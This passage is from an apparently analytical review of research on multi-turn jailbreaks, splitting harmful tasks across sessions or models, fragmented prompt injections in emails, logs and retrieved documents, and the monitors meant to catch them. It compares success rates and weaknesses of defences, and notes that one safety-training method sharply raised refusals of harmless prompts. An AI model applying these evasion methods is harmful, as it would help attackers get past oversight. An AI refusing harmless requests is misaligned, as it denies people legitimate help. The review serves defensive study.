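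### How many tries, and who decides what worked?

An attack will succeed more often if it can restart whenever the model refuses. Its success rate also depends on the judge, usually another language model, which decides whether an answer was harmful. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects using five published attacks (Crescendo, Chain of Attack, Foot-in-the-Door, ActorBreaker and X-Teaming) on the same 159 harmful requests.

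At first each attack kept its original design and could have up to 50 exchanges with the model. The researchers then limited all of them to ten exchanges and three retries per turn, and didn't let them start over. They also compared the verdict of each attack's own judge with a stricter rule, under which three judges had to agree that the attack had worked. The results for GPT-5 were:

| Attack | Original design, own judge | Original design, three judges agree | Limited tries, three judges agree |
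|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

Foot-in-the-Door fell from second place to last, almost entirely because of the change of judge. When the researchers limited its tries but kept its own judge, it still scored 65.4%. Crescendo, which had looked weakest, finished second. Crescendo and X-Teaming held up best, and both write each message in response to the model's last answer. Zhang and colleagues found that how an attack writes its messages mattered more than its rules for retrying. All five attacks use several turns, so the test shows how strongly the number of tries and the choice of judge affect the scores, but not what using several turns adds.

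*MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found the same two effects in 10,389 scripted conversations of two to six turns. On a small DeepSeek model, one judge counted 26.6% of the conversations as successful at the first attempt and 77.9% within ten attempts. A second judge, Llama Guard, counted 83.3% at the first attempt. People who checked a sample of this model's answers agreed with the first judge only 13% of the time and with Llama Guard 77%. But Llama Guard also labelled as harmful 60% of the answers that people considered harmless. On GPT-4.1-mini, people agreed with the first judge more often than with Llama Guard, so neither judge was better for every model.

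Song and colleagues also compared their conversations with single prompts that had the same harmful aims. The advantage of the conversations grew with the number of turns. Six-turn conversations raised the success rate by up to 44.8%, with the largest gains in the kinds of harm where single prompts had done worst and so had the most room for improvement. However, the researchers had kept only conversations that had already worked well on a group of test models, while the single prompts came from a different program and had not been selected this way.

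### Agents that act at every turn

An agent can change something outside the conversation at each turn, such as a file or a database. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafer in Many Turns*, took 365 harmful tasks for agents with access to a web browser, a terminal, files, a database or the note-taking program Notion. They had a language model rewrite each task as a conversation of two to seven turns with the same harmful goal, and gave both versions to six models.

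The attack success rate was 16 percentage points higher on average over several turns than in a single turn. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest increase, from about 45% to 72%, followed by Qwen3-Coder with 23 points and GPT-5.2 with 14. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the smallest, at 8.8 points, but it completed about three quarters of the tasks even in a single turn. Over several turns it completed 85.4% and refused 1.1%. The judge, GPT-4.1, agreed with human reviewers in about 94% of cases.

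Because the goal stayed the same, this is a better comparison than one between different sets of prompts. But only 30.4% of the conversations split the task into parts. In the others, the harmful task stayed whole but was hidden, for example under another name or inside a file that the agent opened later. A monitor that reads one message at a time is more likely to catch these, since a single message may contain the entire harmful instruction.

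Splitting was also no more effective than the extra layer. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, split tasks succeeded 69.4% of the time and the others 73.2%, a difference within the margin of error. In a test on 100 of the conversations, LlamaFirewall, a guardrail that checks both prompts and the agent's actions, lowered the success rate by only 3%.

Li, Yu and colleagues then lengthened the conversations in two ways, using 70 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Dividing the tasks into more steps raised the success rate from 14.3% with the fewest turns to 58.6% with ten. Putting unrelated tasks between the existing steps also raised it. The unrelated tasks didn't divide the harmful request any further, so length or distraction must account for part of the effect.

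*Helpful to a Fault* tested agents with follow-up messages that adapted to what the agent had just done. The agents completed substantially more of the illicit tasks than they did with a single prompt. Because the attacks could adapt, as in the chatbot tests, the gain can't be attributed to splitting alone.

### Requests scattered through a long text

In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) used neither persuasion nor repeated tries. They gave the model one text and asked it to describe the procedure the text implied. They used the same neutral question in every test and did not adapt the text after a refusal.

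The researchers took 100 harmful requests and prepared four versions of each. The first stated the whole request plainly. The second split it into two halves. The third used three fragments, each referring to the one before. The fourth used four fragments and left out a link that the model had to infer. In a harmless example of the fourth version, two fragments might describe a long yellow fruit that grows in bunches, and the model would have to infer that the fruit is a banana before it could use a recipe in the other two.

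Fu and colleagues presented each version on its own and also scattered it through book passages, for a total of 16,000 or 64,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). An automated judge scored the answers from 1 to 5, and only a 5, for completely fulfilling the harmful request, counted as unsafe. They tested 15 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all of which newer models have since replaced.

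Without any surrounding text, the models fulfilled almost none of the plainly worded requests but 44% of the split ones. At 64,000 tokens, the figures rose to 5.5% and 58%, so most of the gap existed even without the added text. At the longest length, GPT-5.2 fulfilled about 22% of the split requests, while Gemini 3 Flash fulfilled 94%. A few models scored as safer as the text grew, but this may only mean that they had trouble finding the fragments, because a confused answer counted as safe.

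The researchers checked whether models failed to refuse because they were too confused to understand the request. They split harmless requests in the same way and asked an open model, GPT-oss-20b, to reconstruct them. It succeeded in 95 to 100% of cases at every length. With harmful requests in four fragments and 64,000 tokens of text, the same model gave an unsafe answer 60% of the time. It could evidently reconstruct the requests, but often didn't refuse the harmful ones. The high reconstruction rate also suggests that splitting alone may reduce a model's ability only a little, and that disguising the answer caused much of the loss Anthropic measured. However, reconstructing a request is easier than answering a hard science question, so the two tests aren't directly comparable.

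Some of the difference between whole and split requests could come from what the fragments contained rather than from the splitting. The whole version contained only the request, so the model had to supply the harmful information itself. The fragments could include technical details from the answer, so a model that "fulfilled" a split request may partly have rearranged what the attacker already knew. For the same reason, a 58% rate of unsafe answers doesn't show how much an attacker would learn.

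When Fu and colleagues had another model check the 300 splits, it confirmed that no fragment contained a complete request, but in 53.7% of the splits it found a sign of harmful intent in at least one fragment. A span-level monitor might have caught some of these splits. The experiment measured only whether the models themselves complied, and its averages combine them with splits where every fragment looked harmless.

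GPT-oss-120b avoided more unsafe answers when it was set to reason more before answering. At 64,000 tokens, it avoided unsafe answers to 12% of the split requests with low reasoning effort, 40% with medium and 63% with high. The reasoning of the smaller GPT-oss-20b gives a possible explanation. At 16,000 tokens, it assembled the request without identifying it as harmful in 72.7% of cases with low effort and 13.0% with high effort, but with high effort it wrote about twelve times as much reasoning.

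Extra safety training also helped, but it made the model refuse more harmless prompts. Fu and colleagues compared a small reasoning model with a version trained using a method called SafePATH. The trained version handled 82% of split requests safely, up from 34% for the original. It also refused 41.2% of a set of harmless prompts designed to reveal excessive caution, up from 1.6%.

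## Can separate harmless-looking requests add up to a harmful task?

When a user sends each piece of a request in a fresh session, the model never has the whole request in its context. The user can combine the answers on their own computer. If an agent carries out the pieces, the results can combine in the files, databases or code that the agent changes.

### Combining a safe model with a weak one

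Glukhov and colleagues described how a user could combine permissible answers from a single model. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, extended the idea to several models. Developers usually test their models one at a time. A strong model can pass because it refuses harmful requests, and a weak one because it isn't capable enough to do much harm. But many harmful tasks can be split into a difficult, harmless part and an easy, harmful part. An attacker can give the first to the strong model and the second to the weak one, without jailbreaking either.

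In the main test, the attacker wanted working programs with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus completed none of the 300 tasks alone, because it nearly always refused. Llama 2 70B rarely refused but completed only 2%. Together, the two models completed 43%. The researchers also had each model do all the parts of the divided tasks itself. Llama 2 70B then completed 3.3% and Claude 3 Opus still completed none, so almost all of the gain came from combining the models rather than dividing the tasks.

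No other pair gained as much. Mistral 7B's success rate rose from 24% alone to 50% with Claude 3 Opus, while Mixtral 8x7B's rose only from 25% to 31%. When these two weak models did every part themselves, dividing the tasks lowered their success rates to 17% and 16%. GPT-4 judged the results, and another language model wrote the tasks.

Jones and colleagues expected the danger to grow as models improved, because success tended to rise with the strength of either model. But a better weak model can also do more without help, so the strong model may contribute less even as the combined success rate rises.

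### How much does the strong model add?

To measure misuse uplift (the attack's score minus the weak model's), researchers need tasks that are too hard for the weak model and that the strong model refuses when asked directly. Brown and colleagues found that existing tests didn't meet both conditions. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, solved more than 90% of the tasks in HarmBench. Two Claude models refused fewer than 0.1% of the questions in WMDP, a test of potentially hazardous knowledge.

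The researchers therefore had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP's biology questions to make them harder and more harmful. They kept a question only if several strong models without safety training agreed on the answer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused it, and smaller models got it wrong in at least four out of five runs. About 1% of the candidates passed, leaving 50 four-option questions. The answer key relies on the strong models' agreement, so a mistake they all made would count as correct.

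GPT-5 scored 1.3% when asked the questions directly, 13% to 19% under the stronger jailbreaks, and 45% to 51% under decomposition attacks. The rise from 1.3% overstates the attacker's gain, because refusals count as wrong answers and blind guessing would score about 25%. Qwen2.5-7B, the attacker's weak model, scored 28% to 33% when it divided the questions and answered every part itself. Compared with that baseline, the decomposition attacks gave an uplift of between 12 and 23 percentage points. The jailbreaks gave no uplift, since even the stronger ones scored below blind guessing.

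Guessing also inflates the scores, which range from 45% to 51%. An attacker that knew some answers and guessed the rest at random would need to know roughly 27% to 35% of the answers to score in that range. With only 50 questions, each is worth two percentage points in a single run, so small differences between attacks mean little.

Decomposition had no such advantage over jailbreaks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers' best decomposition attack scored 65.6%, while a simple single-message jailbreak scored 67.3%. Splitting a request seems to help most against models that resist jailbreaks well. It may also help the attacker avoid detection, since Brown and colleagues found the separate questions harder to detect than jailbreak prompts.

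The uplift also depends heavily on the weak model. Qwen3-235B, a much stronger open model, scored 73% both alone and with GPT-5's help. This zero uplift is not reassuring, because it means the attacker no longer needed the guarded model for these questions. With help from Gemini 2.5 instead, Qwen3-235B gained 12 points. Llama-3.1-405B gained 37 points from GPT-5, but its score alone was low partly because it refused many questions. An attacker can remove an open model's refusals, so the true uplift was probably smaller.

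Brown and colleagues also made 15 cybersecurity questions in the same way. The uplift on these was modest, partly because the strong models refused fewer of them when asked directly.

### Weak models that ask for help when stuck

An attacker can divide a task while carrying it out. In *Divide, Consult, Conquer* (2026), Russinovich, Bullwinkel and colleagues had a weak model work on a task and consult a strong one when it got stuck. Each consultation started a new session, so the strong model had no record of earlier questions. The weak model tested the answers and did the rest of the work itself. The researchers call this "capability laundering".

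The experiments used two sets of 43 cybersecurity tasks. CyBench contains problems from security competitions, and BountyBench contains flaws in real software that the model has to exploit. The strong models were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The weak models were four open models that were small enough to run locally and had their refusals removed.

The researchers counted only tasks that the strong model could solve but refused under a strict safety instruction, and that the weak model had failed to solve alone in up to three attempts. The weak model then had up to three new attempts with the strong model's help. The table gives the number of tasks the weak model solved with this help, out of those that qualified.

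| Weak model | CyBench, with GPT-5.5 | CyBench, with Opus 4.8 | BountyBench, with GPT-5.5 | BountyBench, with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 8 of 14 | 7 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 2 of 3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 of 16 | 4 of 11 | 0 of 9 | 1 of 4 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 6 of 21 | 6 of 15 | 0 of 22 | 0 of 13 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 2 of 21 | 4 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 1 of 8 |

These fractions cover only the tasks that qualified, not the full sets. Gemma-4-31B had already solved 14 of the 43 BountyBench tasks alone, so the three it added with GPT-5.5's help raised its total from 33% to 40%. GPT-5.5 working directly solved 23. The higher percentages with Opus 4.8 don't show that it is the better adviser, because they come from fewer and different tasks.

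Some of the gains may be luck. A model that fails a task three times might solve it on the fourth try without help, and the comparison doesn't subtract such cases. Luck can't have added much to the result for Muse-Glimmer-30B on BountyBench, because new attempts with expert help produced no successes.

How well the weak model used the help mattered more than how often it asked. On one BountyBench task, Gemma-4-31B succeeded after three consultations. Muse-Glimmer-30B consulted Opus 4.8 between 18 and 27 times per attempt on the same task and failed every time. It kept asking about files that Opus 4.8 couldn't open, though Muse-Glimmer-30B could have read them itself. The more successful attacker may therefore leave a provider less evidence, in this case only three technical questions in separate sessions.

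The refusals in this study came from the instruction the researchers added. With only its provider's safeguards, GPT-5.5 solved 32 of the 43 CyBench tasks when asked directly. An attacker could therefore have skipped the weak model on every task that counted. The results show that consultation can get around a strict policy, but they don't show that attackers currently need it for tasks like these. Russinovich and colleagues argue that the added instruction makes their test conservative, because the strong model also received it with every consultation and could still refuse.

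### Pieces that meet in the environment

An attacker using agents may not need to combine the pieces, because one session can write a file that a later session uses, even though the sessions share no memory.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) introduces DecompBench, a benchmark that tests whether separate harmless-looking requests can add up to a harmful task. An article from the researchers' university, Carnegie Mellon, describes it as a tool to help developers find such weaknesses (Williams, 2026, *A Browser Extension for Users, a Stress Test for Developers*). DecompBench contains 253 harmful tasks in a simulated workplace with databases, code repositories, file storage and chat. Nearly half involve financial crime or tampering with audit records, and the rest fall into six other categories, such as data theft and harassment.

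GPT-4o divided each task into three to nine subtasks, with an average of six. The researchers gave each task to seven agents, first whole and then in pieces. They cleared the conversation after every subtask, so only the agent's changes to the workplace carried over. An attack succeeded if every required change was in place at the end. Automatic rules checked about three quarters of the requirements, and a language model judged all or part of the others.

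| Agent | Refused, whole | Refused, divided | Full success, whole | Full success, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3% | 5.7% | 0% | 68.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 6.2% | 0% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 9.1% | 0% | 64.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 93.7% | 16.6% | 0% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 14.6% | 0% | 42.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% | 15.7% | 32.0% |

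Six of the agents refused 88.3% to 96.4% of the whole tasks but only 5.5% to 16.6% of the divided ones, even though refusing a single subtask counted as refusing the task. Their full success rates rose from at most 2.8% on whole tasks to between 42.7% and 68.3% on divided ones.

Kothamasu and colleagues checked whether the subtasks looked harmless on their own by showing all 1,522 to three guard models, without the tasks they came from. Each model labelled about 97% as benign. The 3% that each model flagged would be around 46 subtasks, which could be spread across as many as 18% of the tasks, so a span-level monitor could have interrupted more attacks than the 3% suggests. How useful those flags would be depends on how often the same models flag ordinary office work.

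Most failures on divided tasks came from the agent's mistakes, such as sending a badly formed command to a database. Refusals accounted for 2.8% to 32.1% of the failures, depending on the agent. Better agents would probably make fewer such mistakes, so a low success rate today is a poor safeguard.

Within this group, though, the more capable models did not do better. GPT-5.6-sol completed 20 percentage points fewer divided tasks than GPT-5-mini, and Claude Opus 5 completed 25 points fewer than Claude Haiku 4.5. After reading records of the runs, the researchers attributed this to overthinking. Refusals also explain about half the gap between the two GPT models, since GPT-5.6-sol refused 11 points more of the divided tasks than GPT-5-mini. They explain about a third of the gap between the two Claude models.

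Harmless-looking pieces can also combine in a shared codebase. *MOSAIC-Bench* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) considers an attacker, such as a malicious employee, who can write the tickets that tell a coding agent what to work on. The benchmark has 199 series of three tickets. Each ticket looks like routine work, but together the three changes leave a security hole. The agent handled each ticket in a new session, and an automatic test then tried to exploit the finished program.

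Nine coding agents produced an exploitable program in 53% to 86% of the series of requests and refused only twice across all runs. When the researchers asked four of these agents for the same flaw directly, they produced it 0% to 20.4% of the time. The two Claude models mostly refused, while the two OpenAI models more often wrote a secure version of the code, which also prevents the flaw but would not be counted as a refusal.

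The rates apply to series that passed the researchers' screening, which removed about half the candidates, not to coding work in general. The defender can check the combined code, but AI reviewers that read all the changes together still approved 24.8% of the exploitable programs on average.

### Fewer refusals or easier subtasks?

Dividing a task could help an attacker in two ways. The model may refuse less often because no piece reveals the aim, or the pieces may be easier to carry out than the whole. Making the model better at recognising harmful combinations would remove only the first advantage.

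Dividing knowledge questions appears to help because it avoids refusals. On WMDP questions, which models answer willingly, Brown and colleagues found that dividing a question lowered the score compared with asking it directly. Division therefore has a drawback, and it helps only when the model would refuse the direct question. Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B also scored lower when they worked through divided programming tasks on their own, which is consistent with this.

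Agents' tasks are different, because an agent can lose track of what it is doing in a long job. Qwen3-Coder-30B gives the best evidence, since it attempted most of the DecompBench tasks even when they were whole. Of the tasks it didn't refuse, it completed 21% when they were whole and 33% when they were divided. If fewer refusals had been the only change, its overall success rate would have risen from 15.7% to about 20%. It rose to 32%, so easier subtasks would account for roughly 12 of the 16 points gained, assuming the tasks it refused were about as difficult as the others.

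The other agents refused too many whole tasks for a reliable estimate, but their results fit the same pattern. GLM-5.3 completed seven of the about 26 whole tasks it attempted (27%), compared with 56% of the divided tasks it didn't refuse. GPT-5-mini completed none of the about 30 whole tasks it attempted per run. Even without refusals, these agents would probably have failed many of the whole tasks.

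The subtasks are easier partly because GPT-4o had already planned the work, so the agent only had to carry out each step. An attacker would have to do that planning themselves or use another model to do it.

If the subtasks are easier, a weak model might be able to do them too. Kothamasu and colleagues tested a small Llama model with its refusals removed, and it completed none of the 253 tasks. But they gave it only the whole tasks, so the result doesn't show what an attacker could do by dividing the tasks well for a weak model. DecompBench therefore doesn't measure misuse uplift. As a rough comparison, Qwen3-Coder-30B, which an attacker can run locally, completed 32% of the divided tasks, while GPT-5-mini completed 68%.

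*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) came closer to isolating the effect of separate sessions by keeping the subtasks the same. Nine models received them in a single prompt, over several turns of one conversation, or in separate sessions. The average success rates were 18.7%, 26% and 37.4%, respectively. Refusals also made up a smaller share of the failures when the sessions were separate. Since the task was split in all three versions, the 11-point difference between one conversation and separate sessions is a reasonable estimate of what an attacker gains by spreading the pieces across sessions.

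That estimate is based on only two harmful tasks, with 20 runs for each model and method. An attempt counted as a success if it met half the items on a checklist, a lower threshold than DecompBench's. Two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, showed no meaningful gain from splitting the task.

In another test, Steinberg and Gal let the agent keep its memory of the earlier tickets. If the attacks had worked only because the agent never saw all the tickets together, they should now have failed. Their success rate fell by 22.6 percentage points for GPT-5.3, 15.4 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 10.4 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 2.0 for GPT-5.4, and hardly at all for the Gemini and Kimi agents. The researchers estimate that shared memory closed about half the gap in success rate between divided and direct requests, but by their own figures it closed only 4% to 35% of the gap for the four GPT and Claude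 agents.

The two studies' results may differ because the combined pieces were easier to recognise as harmful in one than in the other. A series of routine tickets can look harmless even when read in full, since the flaw depends on how the changes interact in the code.

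## Can instructions be scattered across documents, tool outputs and agents?

In a fragmented prompt injection, an outsider plants pieces of text where an agent may read them, such as in emails or a public code repository. Unlike the user in a decomposition attack, the outsider can't steer the agent in conversation or combine its answers afterwards. The agent has to come across the pieces, connect them and act on them while working on something else.

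Agents are exposed to this attack because much of their job is connecting scattered information. To add a dinner to a user's calendar, an agent might take the restaurant from one email, the time from a later reply and the address from a website, each possibly written by a different person. An agent that never connected texts by different authors would be safe from the attack, but it couldn't do this task.

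### Whole and fragmented instructions compared

*Divide and Inject* is the most direct test. It gave seven models tools for email, the code-hosting site GitHub or the workplace chat program Slack. Each of the three settings had three ordinary tasks, and the attacker had nine possible goals for each task, making 81 combinations per model. The goals involved leaking data, deleting data or damaging a reputation. The attacker wrote some of the material the agent might read, but couldn't change the user's request.

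Fragmented injections succeeded 61.4% of the time, averaged over the models. Two attacks that kept the instruction whole succeeded less often: 32.8% for one based on an earlier attack called Trojan Hippo, and 30.0% for one called AgentVigil. All three attacks revised their text after failed attempts. The comparison with the Trojan Hippo version is fairer, because that version had the same number of attempts and the same feedback as the fragmented attack.

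The researchers also put the fragments into separate tool outputs. The table compares the success rates.

| Model | Whole instruction (Trojan Hippo version) | Fragments in one text | Fragments in separate tool outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 56.8% | 58.0% | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 46.9% | 65.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 1.2% | 8.6% | 0% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 9.9% | 71.6% | 3.7% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 54.3% | 61.7% | 85.2% |
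| Gemma-4-31B | 37.0% | 91.4% | 37.0% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 23.5% | 72.8% | 33.3% |
| Average | 32.8% | 61.4% | 40.7% |

Fragmenting helped a lot on some models but hardly at all on GPT-4.1. TAP, another attack that uses a whole instruction, succeeded 66.7% of the time on GPT-4.1 and 84.0% on Ministral-3-14B, more often than the fragments in one text. Every attack mostly failed on GPT-5.6-Luna, though the fragments achieved seven of the 81 goals and the whole instruction achieved one.

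The last column matters most for a monitor that reads one tool output at a time, because such a monitor sees the entire attack when all the fragments are in one retrieved text. With the fragments in separate outputs, the attack's average advantage over a whole instruction shrank from 29 points to 8. The attack did better than the whole instruction on four models, equally well on one and worse on two. With twice as much surrounding text, its average rose to 47.6%. This test also changed the attack in other ways that helped the agent connect the pieces, so it doesn't isolate the effect of separating them.

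A user might not notice the attack, because the agents still completed the user's own task in about half of the runs when the fragments were in one text.

### What fragmenting contributed

The successful attacks combined fragments with long, harmless filler text. To separate the two effects, the researchers tested whole and fragmented instructions with and without 8,000 tokens of filler, on the four models where the attack had gained most. Whole instructions succeeded 29.3% of the time without filler and 25.3% with it. Fragmented instructions never succeeded without filler but succeeded 75.3% of the time with it.

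The zero is surprising, because Fu and colleagues found that models fulfilled 44% of split harmful requests even without surrounding text. The difference may be that the user in their test asked the model to work out what the text implied. In an injection, the user has asked for something else, and fragments close together may look like one odd instruction. *Divide and Inject* doesn't test this explanation.

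The researchers also took attacks that had worked and removed one fragment from each. The remaining text still succeeded between 0% and 29.3% of the time, depending on the model and setting. So in some attacks a single fragment contained enough of the instruction for the agent to act on, and a span-level monitor might have recognised it. The researchers required only that no fragment contain the complete instruction, which is weaker than requiring each fragment to look harmless on its own. They didn't run a guard model over the fragments, and they left tests against stronger defences to future work. The results show that agents can obey scattered instructions, but not how often a monitor would miss them.

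### Practising on the target

Fragments succeeded 61.4% of the time when they were adapted to the target agent, but only 5.1% of the time when they weren't. To adapt them, the attacker could make up to 129 trial runs against the same agent for each goal, and could see which tools the agent called and what it changed.

Someone who emails a stranger's agent doesn't normally see any of this. They could practise on their own copy of a popular agent, but the attack would then have to work with the victim's tools, settings and other emails. The researchers tested each attack on the agent they had tuned it for, so the 61.4% is little evidence of how well an attack prepared on another copy would work.

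A goal counted as achieved if any of the trial runs achieved it. If each run had an independent 1% chance of success, 129 runs would produce at least one success 73% of the time. The real runs weren't independent, since each round built on the last, but a single email's chance of success could still be much lower than 61.4%. The comparison with the Trojan Hippo version is still fair because that attack had the same number of runs.

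A low chance of success may be enough for an attacker who can send the same email to thousands of people. But a defender who learns of one copy can search for the others, and that search is harder if the attacker has to tailor the text to each victim.

### Fragments in security logs

Companies increasingly use language models to summarise security logs, which record events such as failed logins. Outsiders can easily plant text in these logs. For example, anyone who tries to log in chooses the username that the log will record. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) explains that an attacker whose text ends up in such a field controls part of the model's prompt. In that paper's tests on GPT-4o-mini, requests to summarise logs were substantially more vulnerable than requests to classify them or recommend a response.

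An attacker can also spread an instruction over several log entries, so that a filter checking one entry at a time never checks the whole instruction at once. *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a 76.4% success rate for this method. Ordinary injections in the same paper succeeded 83.4% of the time on average across three commercial models. If the two figures come from comparable tests, splitting the instruction lowered the success rate by about seven percentage points but gave the attacker a better chance of getting past the filter.

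A combination of input filters, stricter prompts and checks on the model's output removed 90.4% of the attacks, leaving 8.4% that succeeded. The abstract gives one figure for the whole defence, so it's unclear how well it worked against split instructions.

Success rates in this setting vary widely even for whole instructions. *The blind sentinel*, a smaller project that planted complete injections in a simulated network log, counted 362 successes in 2,250 runs (16.1%) on five open models. The 76.4% should therefore not be taken as typical of log-reading systems.

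### Combinations of access

There is even less evidence on observations that are harmful only in combination. *Divide and Inject* (Xiong et al., 2026) studies attacks in which no single observation is enough to make the agent break a rule, but several together are. *Unsafe Only in Combination* considers a related danger, in which an agent can read a stranger's message, open a private database and send data out. Each of these abilities is useful by itself, but together they allow a stranger to obtain private data. The attacker doesn't have to split anything in this case because the message can contain a complete instruction, so a monitor that catches every suspicious message would still stop the attack.

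Hu and Wang spread the pieces of their attack over the messages of three agents, but the pieces were program code for a later step to assemble, not instructions for an agent to follow.

### Files that lose their history

Agents save their work in files that other agents use later. Suppose an agent drafts a price list with made-up figures to test the layout and saves it in a shared folder. A week later, another agent, whose job is to send out price lists, finds the file and emails it to customers. Both acted reasonably. The mistake was possible because nothing in the file showed that the prices were made up.

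Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Fractured Decomposition Attacks on Tool-Using LLM Agents*, call this missing record the provenance gap, where provenance means who wrote a file, when and why. In their attack, an agent creates harmless-looking files in early sessions, and a fresh agent with no memory of those sessions later combines them. The attacker gives the agents their tasks, so this is a decomposition attack rather than an injection by an outsider.

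The researchers tested the file-based attack on 53 data-theft tasks and six models, all of which are now old. It succeeded between 20% and 76% of the time. The gain of up to 28 percentage points reported in the abstract is its lead over Crescendo on one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It led by only 18 points over another attack that did better than Crescendo on that model. On four of the other models, it led the best alternative by between 1 and 13 points, and on Mistral-Small-3.2 it trailed by 16.

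Adding a separate agent that could veto unsafe tool calls hardly helped. The attack success rate fell from 81.1% to 79.3%, a difference of one task out of 53.

Lin and colleagues also tested whether a judge could recognise the attack from the collected requests of all the sessions. GPT-4o-mini flagged 47% of the file-based attacks when it read only the final, smallest requests, and 26% when it read the full series mixed with unrelated harmless requests. It flagged 60% of Crescendo conversations without such additions. The drop from 47% to 26% isn't necessarily due to the unrelated requests, because the judge also read different attack requests in the two tests. The researchers report no false-positive rate, and a stronger judge would probably do better.

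Lin and colleagues propose labeling every file with the session, request and agent that produced it. A monitor could then check the labels whenever an agent combines several files, and flag combinations whose purposes don't fit together. They haven't tested this, and they note that they don't know how often it would flag honest work. The labels could also suffer from the dependency explosion known from provenance graphs, because an agent may read many files before it writes one.

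An outsider might exploit the same gap. If an agent copied part of an outsider's email into its notes, a later agent would find the text among the user's own files, with no sign of who wrote it. A monitor that is stricter with outside material would then judge the text too leniently. Lin and colleagues' experiments don't cover this case.

### Must the system retrieve every piece?

Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) to answer questions from a large collection of documents. The system finds the few passages closest in meaning to the user's question and gives them to the model with the question. The model never reads the rest, so an instruction or claim scattered across documents fails if the system leaves out a piece the model needs.

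Splitting an instruction across documents should be risky for the attacker, because the system has to retrieve every piece. If it retrieved each piece with a probability of 80%, independently of the others, it would retrieve both of two pieces 64% of the time and all of four pieces 41% of the time. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* that systems rarely retrieve even whole planted instructions in response to ordinary questions unless the attacker has written them to be found.

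An attacker who can guess the question can write every piece to match it. *InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) split a false claim over two passages, so that neither stated it and the model had to infer it from both. Across three collections and three retrieval programs, the system retrieved both passages in 95% to 100% of cases, and rewording the question barely changed this rate. Each answer drew on ten passages, which left ample room for the two planted ones.

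Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the false answer 83% to 90% of the time. As in *Divide and Inject*, splitting alone did not make the attack strong. Without additional text tuned to persuade the model, the two passages succeeded only 40% to 66% of the time, less than the best of three single-passage attacks on all three collections.

The split claim's advantage was clearer against filters that remove suspicious passages before the model reads them. The researchers tested five such filters on three collections, and the tuned version of the split claim beat all three one-passage attacks in 14 of the 15 combinations. Its success rate ranged from 15% to 79%, so some filters helped considerably. One filter that compares passages to find contradictions let the attack succeed 57% to 79% of the time, which suggests that a monitor can read the pieces together and still miss the attack if it looks for the wrong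 thing.

Zhang and colleagues planted false answers, not instructions. They found larger models more vulnerable, because these are better at drawing conclusions from several passages. GPT-5.6-Luna, which is much newer than any model they tested, mostly didn't follow scattered instructions. The difference between false answers and instructions probably matters, because developers train models to ignore instructions in retrieved text, but retrieval is only useful if models use the facts in that text. In the paper's illustration, each planted passage is false on its own, so a monitor that checked facts could reject either one without seeing the other.

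The researchers also tested a defence that has the model answer the question from each document separately, then takes the most common answer. This consistently reduced the attack's success, since no single document leads to the false conclusion. But it also markedly lowered accuracy on legitimate questions whose answers depend on several documents.

### The effect of cutting documents into chunks

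Most retrieval systems cut long documents into chunks and search those. According to *Poisoning the Neighborhood* (2026), Google's and Microsoft's services and the popular toolkit LlamaIndex default to or recommend chunks of 500 to 1,024 tokens, usually with overlap between neighbouring chunks.

Chunking can split a planted instruction that its author left whole, so a monitor that checks one chunk at a time never gets the full instruction. Overlapping the chunks prevents this for short instructions. If each chunk is 512 tokens long and shares 128 tokens with the next, any passage of up to 128 tokens appears whole in at least one chunk.

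Chunking can also weaken an attack. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three older methods of planting false answers, which succeeded 84% to 96% of the time in a simple system. The success rates fell to between 12% and 37% when the system also used chunking and a reranker, a second model that sorts the retrieved chunks and keeps those that best answer the question.

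Part of the drop came from chunking. With chunks of 128 characters, the best chunk of a planted document typically kept about a third of the document's measured relevance to the question. But 128 characters is about one sentence, far less than the usual chunk size of 500 tokens or more. At 512 characters, the best chunk kept roughly 70%, so chunking probably weakens the attack less in a typical system.

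Nie and colleagues restored the attack's success to about 90% by putting the question's subject and the false answer together in every chunk, so that each was complete in itself, which is the opposite of fragmenting. A reranker scores chunks higher when they answer the question directly, so the planted text most likely to get through it is also the kind that a span-level monitor has the best chance of catching. A piece that makes sense only beside another piece is more likely to drop out.

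Short pieces may avoid the problem, however. *Poisoning the Neighborhood* describes an attack that plants several related documents to support one false claim. The attack's success didn't fall when the researchers cut the documents into 512-token chunks, and many of the documents were short enough to fit in one chunk. They weren't fragments in the strict sense, since they were related documents supporting the same claim.

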